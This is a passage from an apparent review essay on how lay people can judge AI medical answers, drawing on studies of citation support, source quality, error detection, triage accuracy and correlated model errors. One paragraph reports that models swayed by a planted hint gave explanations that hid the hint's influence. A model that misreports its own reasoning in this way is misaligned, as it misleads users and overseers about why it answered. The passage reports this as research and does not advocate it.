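| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94% | 81% | 49% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100% | 94% | 48% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99% | 87% | 39% |

For all the leading models, more than 94% of links worked and more than 80% of pages were relevant, but the share of supported claims ranged from 39% to 77%. Checking that a link works and that the page is relevant therefore does little to help a reader judge whether the page supports the claim. Practically all of GPT-5.4's links work, so a working link is no evidence of support. Finding that the page is relevant raises the chance of support only from 48% to 51%, assuming that every page that supports a claim is also relevant to it.

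When Onweller and colleagues increased the number of times a model could use its search tools from 2 to 150, the share of supported claims fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. At least 92% of links still worked and led to relevant pages. The researchers suspect that models mix up facts as they draw on more pages. Reports based on only two searches probably contain few citations, so the starting figures are rough, but support also tended to fall between 10 and 150 searches. Any one claim in a report with dozens of links may therefore be less likely to be supported than a claim in a short answer with three, although a user might reasonably expect the opposite.

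### Partial support and strict judges

A claim can be true even if the cited page doesn't contain it, so these figures are not error rates. The model may have learned the claim in training, or read it on another page and attached the wrong link. Most of the failures in recent medical tests are citations of real pages that support only part of a sentence, which is less serious than inventing a paper.

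The results also depend on the scoring rules. The judge used by Onweller and colleagues failed a claim if the cited page contradicted it, did not mention it or left the matter uncertain. A citation at the end of a passage counted for all the uncited sentences before it. If a model wrote three sentences and then cited a page that supported only the last, the first two would fail, even if the link was intended only for the last. The researchers adjusted the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions themselves, but it can still make mistakes.

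In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave 14 models sections from four American guidelines on heart disease, blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes, along with 222 clinical questions that could be answered from the guidelines. The models had to attach an exact quotation to every claim so that a reader could check it without opening another document. A program tested whether the quotations were genuine, and a language model judged whether they supported all, part or none of each claim.

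| Model | Claims with a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Supported after a further search of the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 78% | 93% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98% | 76% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 74% | 92% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98% | 37% | 85% |
| Kimi K3 | 98% | 33% | 88% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36% | 13% | 29% |

Full support ranged from 13% to 78% of all claims. The published counts for the 14 models add up to 7,049 claims with at least one genuine quotation. The quotations fully supported 55% of these claims, partly supported 43%, and gave no support to fewer than 2%. They contradicted two claims.

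In one partly supported claim, Claude Opus 5 wrote that a patient should hear about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, from the 12th week of pregnancy, to reduce the risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation covered the drug, the dose and the purpose, but not the starting week. Adding details missing from the quotation was by far the most common problem. In other cases, the model turned a cautious recommendation into a firm one or applied it to more patients than the guideline did.

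The missing support was often in the text that the model had read. When another model searched the same sections for that support (last column of the table), Claude Opus 5 rose from 37% to 85%, so it had quoted too little for most of its partly supported claims. Its sentences also tended to be longer than GPT-5.4's and so contained more to support, but it still did worse than GPT-5.4 on sentences of the same length. Explicitly telling the models to support every point improved most of them.

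It can still be right to judge details strictly, because a patient may act on a drug's starting week, its dose or who should avoid it, even though each is a small part of a sentence. Zhang and colleagues compared their language-model judge with two human raters on 70 cases. Agreement was close, at 0.86 and 0.81 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, but both raters had co-written the study. Two other language models agreed with the judge less closely, at 0.79 and 0.65, so a different judge would give somewhat different percentages.

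Even a fully supported claim can be wrong, as Zhang and colleagues point out, because the guideline may be out of date. The test was also easier than everyday use. The researchers had GPT-4o mini write the questions from the guidelines, so every question should have had a good source, and the models did not have to find it on the open web.

### The sources behind health answers

The reliability of a supported claim depends on who published the cited page. For *Authority Signals in AI Cited Health Sources*, Jacques, Datuowei and colleagues (2026) asked ChatGPT 5.2 Pro 100 common health questions on 11 January 2026, requesting linked sources each time. They classified the 615 working sources it supplied.

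About three quarters of the sources came from established institutions, which the researchers defined to include encyclopedias and news media. Medical institutions accounted for 31% of all sources, government bodies for 19%, encyclopedias for 11%, professional associations for 9% and peer-reviewed journals for 6%. Most of the rest came from commercial health sites and private practices' websites. Wikipedia was the most common single source, at 10.7%, just ahead of two American hospital groups, Mayo Clinic (9.9%) and Cleveland Clinic (9.8%).

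This is reassuring about the publishers, but Jacques and colleagues did not test whether the pages supported the answers. ChatGPT might also choose different sources when users don't ask for any. Voters in Search Arena, who asked mostly about other topics, seemed to prefer different sources. Answers that cited Wikipedia won slightly fewer votes than expected, while those that cited social media and community blogs won slightly more. Miroyan and colleagues suggest that Wikipedia articles are often too broad for the question or too slow to cover recent events.

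A reader who opens a cited page may look for further signs of quality, such as a named author or a note that a doctor has reviewed the text. Nearly two thirds of the pages that ChatGPT cited named no author, and 70% had no statement of medical review. Review statements are also a doubtful guide to quality, because they appeared on 71% of the pages from commercial health sites but on only 13% of government pages and 11% of journal articles. Someone who trusted only pages with a review statement would prefer many commercial sites to a national health service.

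The sources an AI cites on scientific questions may depend on which ones it could access. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, asked five AI tools to find articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern that brings severe storms to western Europe. A human review had identified 102. The best tool, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, found 42. When the researchers logged in to their university library, Codex found 82 and Anthropic's Claude Code found 79, up from 15.

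Paywalls were only one obstacle. One publisher's website blocked Claude Code even though many of its articles were free to read, and some older articles were online only as scanned images. As a result, the tools together found 78% of the articles published since 2020 but only 48% of those from 1995 to 2019. A lay user normally has no library login, so ten links that all agree may cover only recent, free articles and leave out older work that disagrees. The study counted the missing articles but did not test whether they would have changed an answer.

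A peer-reviewed paper can itself contain false citations. Eye on Optics' *Fake citations abound in medical literature* (2026) reports on an audit in *The Lancet* that found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers. The rate had grown more than twelvefold since 2023. But the researchers screened 2.5 million papers, so only about one in 890 was affected. A reader who opens a cited paper is much more likely to find that it doesn't contain the claim it was cited for than that its references are fake.

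### What a reader learns by opening one link

Goldman's novice can't verify an expert's esoteric statements, but a citation lets the novice do an easier check, which is whether the source supports them. A person who has no idea whether a drug is safe in pregnancy can still see whether the cited page says it is, for which women, and at what dose. If it does, the reader can rely on the publisher instead of the AI on that point. The page and the answer don't count as two independent sources, though, since the AI may have taken the claim from the page.

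The doctors' ratings of CORA give a rough estimate of how much checking citations helps. The citations seemed to support 143 of 168 right answers (85%) and 11 of 24 wrong ones (46%). If a system is wrong 5% of the time, finding support would lower the chance of error to 2.8%, and finding none would raise it to 16%. This is a bigger difference than a hedge makes. A missing claim is therefore a reason to open another link or ask someone, but rejecting the answer outright would usually be a mistake, because 84% of unsupported answers would still be right. These figures come from one system and from doctors who looked at all the citations, so a lay reader who opens a single link will learn less.

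It makes sense for readers to open the link behind a claim they plan to act on. If the page doesn't contain the claim, the rest of the answer also deserves more suspicion, because unsupported claims seem to appear together.

A few such checks can also show how carefully a system cites. Suppose a user thinks a system is equally likely to be one whose sources support 77% of its claims, like Claude Opus 4.5, or one whose sources support 39%, like GPT-5 Mini. Finding one supported claim raises the chance that it is the better kind from 50% to 66%, and finding five in a row, each from a separate answer, raises it to 97%. A patient can build this track record without ever learning the right diagnosis, but it doesn't measure whether the system's answers are accurate.

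Even when the linked page contains the claim, *When fluency outpaces provenance* points out that a source must also suit the user's situation and what they intend to do. The reply that tells the man with the numb fingers to wait a few days might link to a hospital's page on pressed nerves. The page may recommend waiting for people who have pressed a nerve, but he can't learn from it whether he has. It may also list the symptoms that call for an ambulance, which the reply left out, and he can read that list in less than a minute.

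## Judging the content: plausibility and the detection of wrong answers

Readers who never open a link can still judge whether an answer sounds right. An answer is plausible to someone if it fits what they already believe, so a claim about kidneys may seem plausible to a physicist and absurd to a kidney specialist. How well plausibility works as a cue therefore depends on the reader as well as the system. The results of two experiments on medical answers seem to conflict on how well it works. In one, people called answers that physicians had rated low in accuracy valid 87% of the time. In the other, people judged wrong answers accurate only 23% of the time.

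### Doctors' answers and GPT-3's answers

The first experiment used GPT-3, a model older than ChatGPT. In *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) took 150 questions that patients had asked doctors on the telemedicine site HealthTap and had GPT-3 answer them too. Four physicians judged whether each GPT-3 answer was accurate, giving 3 points for yes, 2 for maybe and 1 for no. The researchers classed the 56% of answers that scored at least 10 of the 12 possible points as high in accuracy, and the rest as low. They then picked 30 high-accuracy answers, 30 low-accuracy answers and 30 answers by doctors.

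Three groups of 100 people each read ten answers, and the researchers kept the results from 294 people. The first group guessed whether a doctor or an AI had written each answer. They were right about half the time, and were just as confident when they were wrong. The second group rated the answers without knowing who had written them.

| | Doctors | GPT-3, high accuracy | GPT-3, low accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
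| Called valid | 81% | 95% | 87% |
| Trustworthy (1–5) | 3.85 | 4.26 | 4.06 |
| Complete and satisfactory (1–5) | 3.55 | 4.03 | 3.77 |
| Would follow the advice (1–5) | 3.68 | 4.00 | 3.85 |
| Would seek medical attention (1–5) | 3.42 | 3.56 | 3.66 |

People rated the low-accuracy answers slightly below the high-accuracy ones for validity, trust and completeness, but all these gaps could be due to chance. When their validity ratings are treated as yes-or-no verdicts, people told the two kinds apart with an AUC of 0.54, where 0.5 is guessing. Length can't explain their ratings, because all three kinds of answer averaged between 40 and 47 words.

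The third group saw a label attributing all the answers to a doctor, an AI, or a doctor assisted by AI. The "doctor" label raised trust in the high-accuracy GPT-3 answers to 4.55, compared with 4.10 under each of the other labels, but had no detectable effect on the low-accuracy ones. Readers may have noticed something better about the accurate answers. But only about a third of the group saw each label, so this difference may be due to chance.

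These results are weaker evidence of overreliance than the paper's title suggests, because a low-accuracy answer was not necessarily wrong. In the preprint, *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), "maybe" meant that the information was debatable or depended heavily on the situation. One yes and three maybes add up to 9 points, so an answer could count as low in accuracy without any physician finding a mistake. The physicians also knew that an AI had written the answers. When six other physicians rated answers without knowing the source, they found GPT-3's about as accurate as the doctors'.

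The comparison with doctors is also less alarming than it looks. Some of the HealthTap doctors had evidently typed in a hurry, and one wrote in a reply about taping fingers that "you can gt a tight ring". People found GPT-3's answers much easier to understand than the doctors', whether the accuracy of those answers was high or low. Shekar and colleagues also write that participants would seek unnecessary medical attention, but participants' willingness to seek it did not clearly differ between the three kinds of answer, and the ratings do not show which patients needed care.

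### Fifteen answers about common symptoms

Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people, most of them in Germany, the UK and Switzerland, 15 short exchanges between a patient and a chatbot. Three exchanges covered each of five problems: chest pain, a rash, a headache with disturbed vision, heartburn and a child with a high fever. The researchers had an AI tool write ten right answers and five wrong ones. Participants rated how far they agreed that the advice was accurate and that they would follow it.

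| Answer | Judged accurate | Neutral | Judged inaccurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong: headache with disturbed vision | 36% | 23% | 42% |
| Wrong: chest pain | 27% | 31% | 42% |
| Wrong: rash | 22% | 20% | 58% |
| Wrong: child with high fever | 17% | 11% | 71% |
| Wrong: heartburn | 11% | 12% | 77% |
| All ten right answers | 75% | 11% | 14% |

Counting "judged accurate" as acceptance gives an AUC of 0.76, far better than in the GPT-3 experiment. People also trusted wrong answers about two points less than right ones on a seven-point scale. Their average willingness to follow the advice was 3.1 for wrong answers and 5.1 for right ones.

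Denecke and Gabarron call accuracy the strongest predictor of trust, but they compared it only with age, gender, previous use of chatbots for medical advice and self-rated health literacy, none of which had a clear effect. They left out tone and disclaimers, so their analysis can't show that accuracy matters more than either. They also tested whether people with high health literacy trusted the answers more overall, not whether they were better at spotting wrong ones. So it remains unclear whether the frequent users who told KFF they could recognise false health information from AI really could.

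The study has other limits. The researchers judged the accuracy of the answers themselves, and no clinician checked their judgments. They did not vary accuracy, tone and disclaimers independently, so a wrong answer could also differ from a right one in its tone or disclaimer. Participants said what they would do about somebody else's symptoms rather than what they had done about their own. Because 115 people rated the same five wrong answers, the study provides good evidence about those five but little about the many other ways an answer can be wrong.

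### Why the two results differ

Most participants rejected the answer about heartburn, which told the patient to ignore the problem and added that "Heartburn is never dangerous." Anyone who has heard of one exception can reject that claim. The answer about a headache with disturbed vision said "It's probably just eye strain or dehydration" and advised rest and water. Most people have had a headache from one of those causes, and more than a third of participants judged the answer accurate.

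Denecke and Gabarron suggest that false reassurance is easier to detect when a symptom is widely known to be dangerous, as chest pain is, and harder with rashes or heartburn. Their figures don't fit this well, since people were best at catching the wrong answer about heartburn and among the worst at catching the one about chest pain. Detection may have depended more on how obvious the mistake was, but the study used only one wrong answer per problem, so it can't separate the effect of the mistake from that of the symptom.

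Participants also knew more about these subjects. Most adults have some idea of what to do about a fever, but one HealthTap patient asked whether lung reduction surgery would fix subcutaneous emphysema, which is air trapped under the skin. GPT-3 replied that the surgery might help but wasn't guaranteed to. The doctor said no, because the air usually comes from a collapsed lung, which needs a drainage tube. A reader who has never heard of the condition has no prior belief that conflicts with GPT-3's answer, and the answer's caution makes it sound sensible. In the first experiment by Steyvers and colleagues, readers judged answers to multiple-choice and trivia questions and did only slightly better than Shekar's participants, with an AUC of about 0.6.

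The order of the answers may also have helped participants spot the wrong ones. Denecke and Gabarron number three answers for each problem, and the wrong one is always second. If participants saw the exchanges in that order, they read each wrong answer right after a correct one about the same symptom. Someone who had just read that chest pain could be a heart attack and required an ambulance would easily notice that the next answer disagreed. In the GPT-3 experiment, by contrast, people read only one answer per question, as most chatbot users do.

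So neither result is a general detection rate. A recent review, *Generative AI and health misinformation*, concludes that users often accept incomplete, misleading or low-quality medical explanations as evidence-based. That fairly describes how people respond to subtle errors on unfamiliar subjects, but it is too pessimistic about blatant errors on familiar ones.

Even the more encouraging rates would lead people to reject many right answers. Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers, 950 of them right, and readers reject right and wrong answers at the average rates in Denecke and Gabarron's study (13.6% and 57.9%). They would reject 29 of the 50 wrong answers and 129 of the right ones, so about four in five of the rejected answers would be right. Rejecting answers at these rates would be better than accepting them all only if accepting a wrong answer did at least 4.4 times as much damage as rejecting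 a right one.

### What lay readers miss in newer models' answers

*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) compared how lay people and physicians rated answers from three 2025 models. GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each answered 30 medical questions from an internet forum. Five physicians rated the answers for accuracy and completeness, and ten lay people rated how trustworthy and actionable they were. None of the raters knew which model had written which answer.

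| Average rating (1–5) | GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (physicians) | 4.03 | 3.65 | 3.49 |
| Completeness (physicians) | 4.19 | 3.24 | 2.98 |
| Trustworthiness (lay people) | 3.98 | 3.91 | 3.83 |
| Actionability (lay people) | 4.36 | 3.87 | 3.65 |

The lay readers trusted all three models about equally, although the physicians saw clear differences, especially in completeness. Omissions are hard to spot for readers who judge an answer by its plausibility, since everything it says may be true. Lay readers did notice that some answers gave clearer steps to take, and their ranking of the models on this matched the physicians' ranking on accuracy.

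The researchers also tested whether lay people placed more trust in the particular answers that physicians thought more accurate. The correlation was 0.03 for GPT-5, 0.12 for Claude and 0.47 for Gemini. These figures need some interpretation, because the raters within each group often disagreed with one another. The reliability of the average ratings was only about 0.5 in both groups, and unreliable ratings limit how high a correlation can go:

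highest likely correlation = √(reliability of one rating × reliability of the other)

The ceiling here is about √(0.49 × 0.50), or 0.5, so lay trust in Gemini's answers followed the physicians' view about as closely as the ratings allowed, while trust in GPT-5's hardly followed it. With 30 questions per model, however, the true correlation for GPT-5 could be anywhere from about −0.3 to 0.4. Lay trust was more closely related to how logically consistent the physicians found an answer, perhaps because lay readers can follow an argument without knowing whether its premises are true. Those correlations were 0.50 for GPT-5 and 0.45 for Gemini, but only 0.11 for Claude.

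Reasoning that looks sound may also have little to do with how the model reached its answer. In another test, Afolabi and colleagues gave the same three models 100 medical exam questions, each with a hint naming a wrong option as correct. Accuracy fell from around 90% to between 13% and 26%. The hint almost never appeared in the explanations from GPT-5 and Gemini, and it appeared in about half of Claude's. Someone reading only the explanation would usually see medical reasons for the wrong option and no sign that it came from a hint. A patient who writes "I'm sure it's just a pinched nerve" may be giving a similar hint, though the researchers tested only explicit hints on exam questions.

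### Choosing between a better and a worse answer

*Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026) showed people pairs of answers to 30 questions on general topics, such as Ponzi schemes and the best Marvel film. The better answer drew on relevant source passages and, for some questions, covered more of the topic. The weaker one either came from the model's memory, without sources, or covered only one aspect of the topic. Participants said on a five-point scale which answer they trusted more, then did so again after seeing the same pair with an explanation.

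Without explanations, people trusted the better answer more in only 84 of 300 comparisons (28%). The other 216 include ties, because the scale had a middle point. But people first favoured the weaker answer in at least 69 of these, the number in which they switched to the better one after reading the explanations. Their comments suggest this was because they liked answers that were clear and named practical resources, and because specific examples raised their trust whether or not the examples were true.

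With explanations, people trusted the better answer more in 165 comparisons (55%). Of the three kinds of explanation that helped, links from individual statements to their sources changed the most preferences from the weaker answer to the better one (27), followed by lists of supporting passages (23) and notes on whether the answer had missed part of the topic (19). People tended to value sources on factual questions but dismiss them on matters of taste.

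The explanations gave people information they could not have got from the text, such as that a weaker answer had "no traceable origin". This is close to being told which answer to choose, and the explanations were always truthful. To give such explanations, a commercial system would first have to identify its own poor answers. Łajewska and Balog defined quality by sources and coverage, so a weaker answer could still be correct, and preferring it was not always a mistake. Six of the 21 participants completed every set of questions and so supplied 180 of the 300 comparisons.

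Trained readers can agree more readily on which answer is better than on which answers contain errors. In *Human vs. artificial intelligence*, evaluators at beginner, advanced and expert level compared physicians' advice on medicines with ChatGPT's. At every level, they preferred the physicians' answer at least 97% of the time. But beginners found factual errors in 46% of ChatGPT's answers, advanced evaluators in 33% and experts in 56%. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, their agreement was 0.94 on which answer was better and 0.49 on which answers contained errors.

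### Comparing an answer with one's own beliefs

When people describe how they catch a chatbot's mistakes, they mostly mention what they already knew. One person interviewed for *Bias, Accuracy, and Trust* (2025) noticed incorrect points on subjects "I was already researching". Another could sometimes tell because the wording seemed weird. In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), 68% of participants had experienced hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). More than half of them had recognised the hallucinations by the poor quality of the content, and some mentioned contradictions of common sense.

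Such accounts include only the mistakes that people noticed. A participant in the same study said, "I haven't noticed them, but I can't rule out being affected". Someone who has caught three absurd answers and missed ten believable ones will remember the three, and may conclude that a chatbot's mistakes are easy to spot.

*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) fact-checked 50 real conversations. Twelve responses made factual claims, and nine of those contained at least one error. Most errors were believable, such as a number that was slightly off or an invented book title by a real author. Two concerned health. One response understated deaths from pregnancy in the United States, and another misattributed a recommended limit on sugar. In two cases, the user chose the response with the most mistakes. By contrast, one user who was an expert on Italian comics kept testing the model until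 it made something up. The sample is far too small to give an error rate, but the examples illustrate that common sense is little help in spotting a number that is only slightly wrong.

Some of the errors were "zombie statistics", false figures that even reputable sources sometimes repeat. A reader who has seen such a figure before will find it plausible for the same reason the model produced it, which is that other sources repeat it. The reader is then in the position of Goldman's second adviser, who merely repeats the first.

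Expertise helps people detect wrong answers, but experts still accept some of them. Chanda and colleagues tested doctors whose invitations did not mention that some of the system's answers would be wrong. These doctors sometimes gave up a correct answer for the system's wrong one.

The effort a task requires may also matter. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several chatbots in three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface features and accepted wrong answers that were well written. They also tended to confuse separate criteria, such as correctness and relevance. The researchers also changed the scoring method each round, so the denser material may not have been the only cause.

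Plausibility is likely to become a less valid cue as models make fewer blatant mistakes. If half of a system's errors were like the heartburn answer and half like the headache answer, Denecke and Gabarron's participants would reject about 59% of them. If the developer then fixed all the blatant ones, the system would be more accurate, but people would reject only 42% of the remaining errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) argues that nearly every output of current models is fluent enough to seem plausible on the surface. It adds that as models answer "I don't know" more often, the remaining errors are mostly stated confidently.

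### True but surprising answers

People who judge answers by plausibility also mark down correct ones that contradict a common belief, as Landrum and colleagues found with accurate but counterintuitive advice on cholesterol and chest pain. How much a reader should discount a surprising answer depends on how reliable the system is. As with hedges, the reader should multiply the prior odds that the claim is true by a likelihood ratio, which here is the probability that the system would assert the claim if it were true, divided by the probability that it would assert it if it were false.

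Suppose a system is right on 95% of yes-or-no questions, whether the true answer is yes or no. It is then 19 times as likely (0.95 / 0.05) to give an answer when that answer is true as when it is false.

| Reader's belief in the claim beforehand | Justified belief after the system asserts it |
|---|---|
| 50% | 95% |
| 20% | 83% |
| 10% | 68% |
| 5% | 50% |
| 1% | 16% |

When a system that is right 95% of the time says a claim is true, a reader who gave the claim only a 20% chance beforehand should now think it is probably true. Only a reader who was already more than 95% sure the claim was false should still think so. For a system that is right 80% of the time, the threshold is 80%. Readers should go with their own belief only when it is more reliable than the system. Many people are sure enough that heartburn can sometimes be dangerous, so they were right to reject the answer that said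 otherwise, but few have equally good grounds for their beliefs about fat and cholesterol.

The calculation assumes that the reader's errors and the system's errors are independent, and that readers know how reliable each is. It also covers only what to believe, not what to do. Someone with chest pain who thinks reassuring advice is 83% likely to be right should still go to hospital, because a 17% chance of a missed heart attack is far too high.

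The man with the numb fingers can't easily choose between the replies by judging which sounds right. He has woken with a numb arm before, so a pressed nerve seems plausible, but he has also heard that sudden numbness can mean a stroke. He isn't sure enough of either belief to overrule a reliable system.

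## Follow-up questions, second opinions and agreement between systems

In most experiments so far, people read answers to questions that somebody else had written. A man with numb fingers who consults an AI has to write his own question, and he may not think to mention that he also dropped his cup. He can then ask a follow-up question, answer one from the AI, or ask another system. Each of these steps can correct a mistake or introduce a new one.

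### People using chatbots on medical scenarios

*New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (Bean, Rocher and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised experiment with 1,298 people who matched the demographics of UK adults. Participants read scenarios that doctors had written, such as a young man who develops a severe headache after a night out, or a new mother who is constantly exhausted and out of breath. They had to name the likely condition and choose what to do, such as seeing a GP or going to hospital. Some consulted a language model, while a control group used traditional sources, such as a search engine or their own judgement. *LLM chatbots look smart in tests* (Adlam) reports that the experiment used ten scenarios and three models, GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+. All three models date from 2024, and newer ones have since overtaken them.

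People with a language model made no better decisions than the control group. According to figures cited in *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), the right condition was among the top three 94.9% of the time when the models read the scenarios themselves, but only 34.5% of the time when a lay person passed on the details.

Participants often didn't know which details the model needed, and slightly different wordings could produce very different answers. Replies also mixed good and bad advice, and users struggled to tell them apart. In the 30 conversations the researchers read, people often gave incomplete or incorrect information, and the models sometimes gave misleading information (Nature Asia, 2026). When a model listed three possible conditions, one of the researchers said, "people were left to guess which of those can fit" (Briefly, *AI chatbots pose 'dangerous' risk when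 giving medical advice, study suggests*).

A rough formula shows how these problems add up:

chance of a right conclusion = P(user gives enough detail) × P(model names the right condition, given enough detail) × P(user picks that condition from the reply)

Suppose the three probabilities are 70%, 95% and 50%. Users would reach the right conclusion 33% of the time, close to the figure in the experiment. The 70% and 50% are invented, but they show why a medical exam score is such a poor guide to how a consultation will go. An exam tests only the middle step, because the question supplies every detail and the examiner marks the model's choice, not the patient's. Making the model perfect would raise the 33% only to 35%, whereas it would rise to 67% if users always picked the right condition from the reply.

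Participants were also acting out scenarios about someone else's illness. A person who is really in pain may know details that a scenario leaves out, and has more reason to keep asking questions.

### Letting the system ask the questions

Doctors ask patients for details they might not think to mention. Breda and colleagues, who work at Google, tested whether an AI system does better when it asks too. Between June 2025 and April 2026, 13,917 users of the Fitbit app described their symptoms to one of five randomly assigned versions of an assistant, all running on Gemini 2.0 Flash. In one version the user led the conversation, as with an ordinary chatbot. Two versions covered what doctors learn to ask about, such as when a symptom began and what makes it worse, and two chose their own questions.

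For the 1,228 participants who reported a diagnosis from a health professional, the researchers checked whether it was among the assistant's five suggestions. The diagnosis was included 77.5% of the time for the versions with doctors' questions and 72.1% for those that chose their own, a difference that could be due to chance. On average, these four versions had 27.57% higher accuracy than the user-led one. That is a large improvement whether the figure is relative, which would put the user-led version's accuracy at about 59%, or in percentage points, which would put it at about 47%.

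The model was the same throughout, so the gain came from its instructions. A user might get some of that gain by telling a chatbot to ask for all the information it needs before answering, though Breda and colleagues tested only instructions they had written themselves.

Researchers gave doctors transcripts of 517 conversations between patients and an AI assistant, and the doctors' lists of possible diagnoses were less accurate than the assistant's. The doctors were at a disadvantage because they could not ask their own questions. The experiment also measured only the assistant's list, not what patients concluded from it, and someone who reads five possible diagnoses still has to decide which one to act on.

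### Tests of ChatGPT Health

In February 2026, a month after OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) published *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They gave the system 60 case descriptions written by clinicians, each in 16 variants, and asked it to choose between staying at home, seeing a doctor within weeks, seeing one within 24 to 48 hours, and going to an emergency department immediately. In 33 of 64 responses to clear emergencies (51.6%), it chose a less urgent option than the emergency department.

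Those 64 responses came from only four case descriptions, which covered severe asthma attacks and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood. Asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. In another 128 responses about stroke, anaphylaxis, meningitis and a torn aorta, ChatGPT Health never chose too low a level. That is somewhat reassuring for the man with the numb fingers, if his symptoms are typical of a stroke and he describes them fully.

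Accuracy rose from 54.6% when the description contained only symptoms and history to 77.9% when it also included findings such as test results. For a mild sore throat, ChatGPT Health recommended staying at home every time if a test for strep bacteria was negative. Without the test result, it recommended seeing a doctor within two days in 13 of 16 responses. The researchers count these 13 responses as errors, but a doctor without the result might also want the test.

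The patient's account can also change the advice. In borderline cases, a remark that family or friends thought the symptoms were minor raised the share of changed recommendations from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all the changed recommendations stayed within the medically acceptable range. In a further test, a banner with a crisis line appeared for only 4 of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts, and not reliably for the more serious ones. Ramaswamy and colleagues point out that people can't learn when to rely on a safeguard that works unpredictably.

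The prompt in this test required the system to answer with a single letter and not ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tried other formats on six general models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not on ChatGPT Health itself. The table covers the basic versions of the same four emergency descriptions.

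| Wording of the case | Form of the answer | Scored as too low |
|---|---|---|
| Original | One letter, as in the first test | 17% |
| Original | Free text | 35% |
| As a patient might write it | One letter | 21% |
| As a patient might write it | Free text | 50% |

ChatGPT Health was wrong on one of these four basic versions, so the 51.6% figure depends heavily on the variants as well as the choice of conditions.

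The free-text answers explain much of the difference between formats. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models named the condition and told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, to see someone that day, and to go to an emergency department if the readings were high or they couldn't check. Two language models assigned each answer one of the four levels, and they often scored this one as "within 24 to 48 hours". Across all 60 cases, 60% of the free-text answers made the advice depend on something the patient had not mentioned, and 37% asked a question, but the test ended before the patient could reply.

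Fraile Navarro and colleagues conclude that the original failure rate reflects the format as much as the models, and the table supports them. But a patient has to act on the free text, not the letter. Someone with a ketone meter can follow the advice, but someone who stops reading at "get seen today" may book an appointment for the afternoon. The conditional answer leaves part of the medical assessment to the patient, who was often the weak point in the Oxford experiment.

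Newer systems still differ on serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compares three of them on questions about breathing problems. Among 50 high-risk responses from each, ChatGPT-5.5 recommended care that was not urgent enough in 4, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 and Grok 4.1 in 11. These counts are small, and the study, like the other triage tests, measures what a system recommends, not what a patient does.

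### How often people check elsewhere

Few people seem to seek a second opinion on the health information a chatbot gives them. Yun and Bickmore (2025) surveyed 297 online workers, of whom 63 had used chatbots for health information. Twelve of the 63 (19%) had cross-checked what the chatbot told them, and 30 (48%) had followed its advice. Because the sample is so small, the true rate of cross-checking among similar users could be from about 11% to 30%.

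Both rates were lower than for search engines, health websites, forums or social media. People may check chatbots less because they act on them less. The survey's abstract does not report how many of the 30 who followed the advice had checked it first, which would be the best measure of the risk. In KFF's poll, most of those who had asked AI about their physical health then saw a doctor or other provider. This is more reassuring, but they may have planned to go anyway.

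In the 2025 survey, only 5 of the 214 people who answered about checking information from search engines and websites had used an AI tool as a second opinion. That may have changed as chatbots have spread, and asking a second chatbot takes only a minute.

### What agreement between two systems is worth

If two systems each answer 90% of four-option questions correctly, and their errors are independent and spread evenly over the three wrong options, they will seldom agree on a wrong answer. Suppose instead that the second system errs on half the questions the first gets wrong, and that it gives the same wrong answer in 60% of these shared errors. For 10,000 questions, the results are as follows.

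| | Independent errors | Shared errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 8,100 | 8,500 |
| Both wrong, same answer | 33 | 300 |
| Both wrong, different answers | 67 | 200 |
| One right, one wrong | 1,800 | 1,000 |
| Agreed answers that are wrong | 0.4% | 3.4% |

Shared errors make agreement about eight times as likely to be misleading. Agreement is still useful, since 3.4% is about a third of the 10% error rate of one system alone. As a cue to whether the first system is right, agreement has an AUC of 0.93 in the independent case and 0.82 in the shared one. The AUC was 0.56 for hedges in the study by Sadi and colleagues and about 0.70 for supporting citations in the test of CORA, but those two figures come from real systems, while the figures for agreement come from an invented example.

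Disagreement is even more informative. With shared errors, agreement raises the chance that the first system is right from 90% to 97%, while disagreement lowers it to 42%. In one in six disagreements, both systems are wrong. The user can't tell which system is right, if either, without further evidence, but does know that the question needs a pharmacist, a doctor or at least a look at the sources.

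Many medical decisions have only two options, such as whether to go to hospital, so two systems that are both wrong about one always agree. With the same error rates, 1.2% of agreed answers would be wrong if the errors were independent, and 5.6% if they were shared.

### How many errors systems share

The 60% in the example comes from *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), which compared 71 models' answers to 14,042 multiple-choice questions with four options each. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong options at random. Some of these cases may be mistakes in the answer key, which would make the models' errors look more alike than they are.

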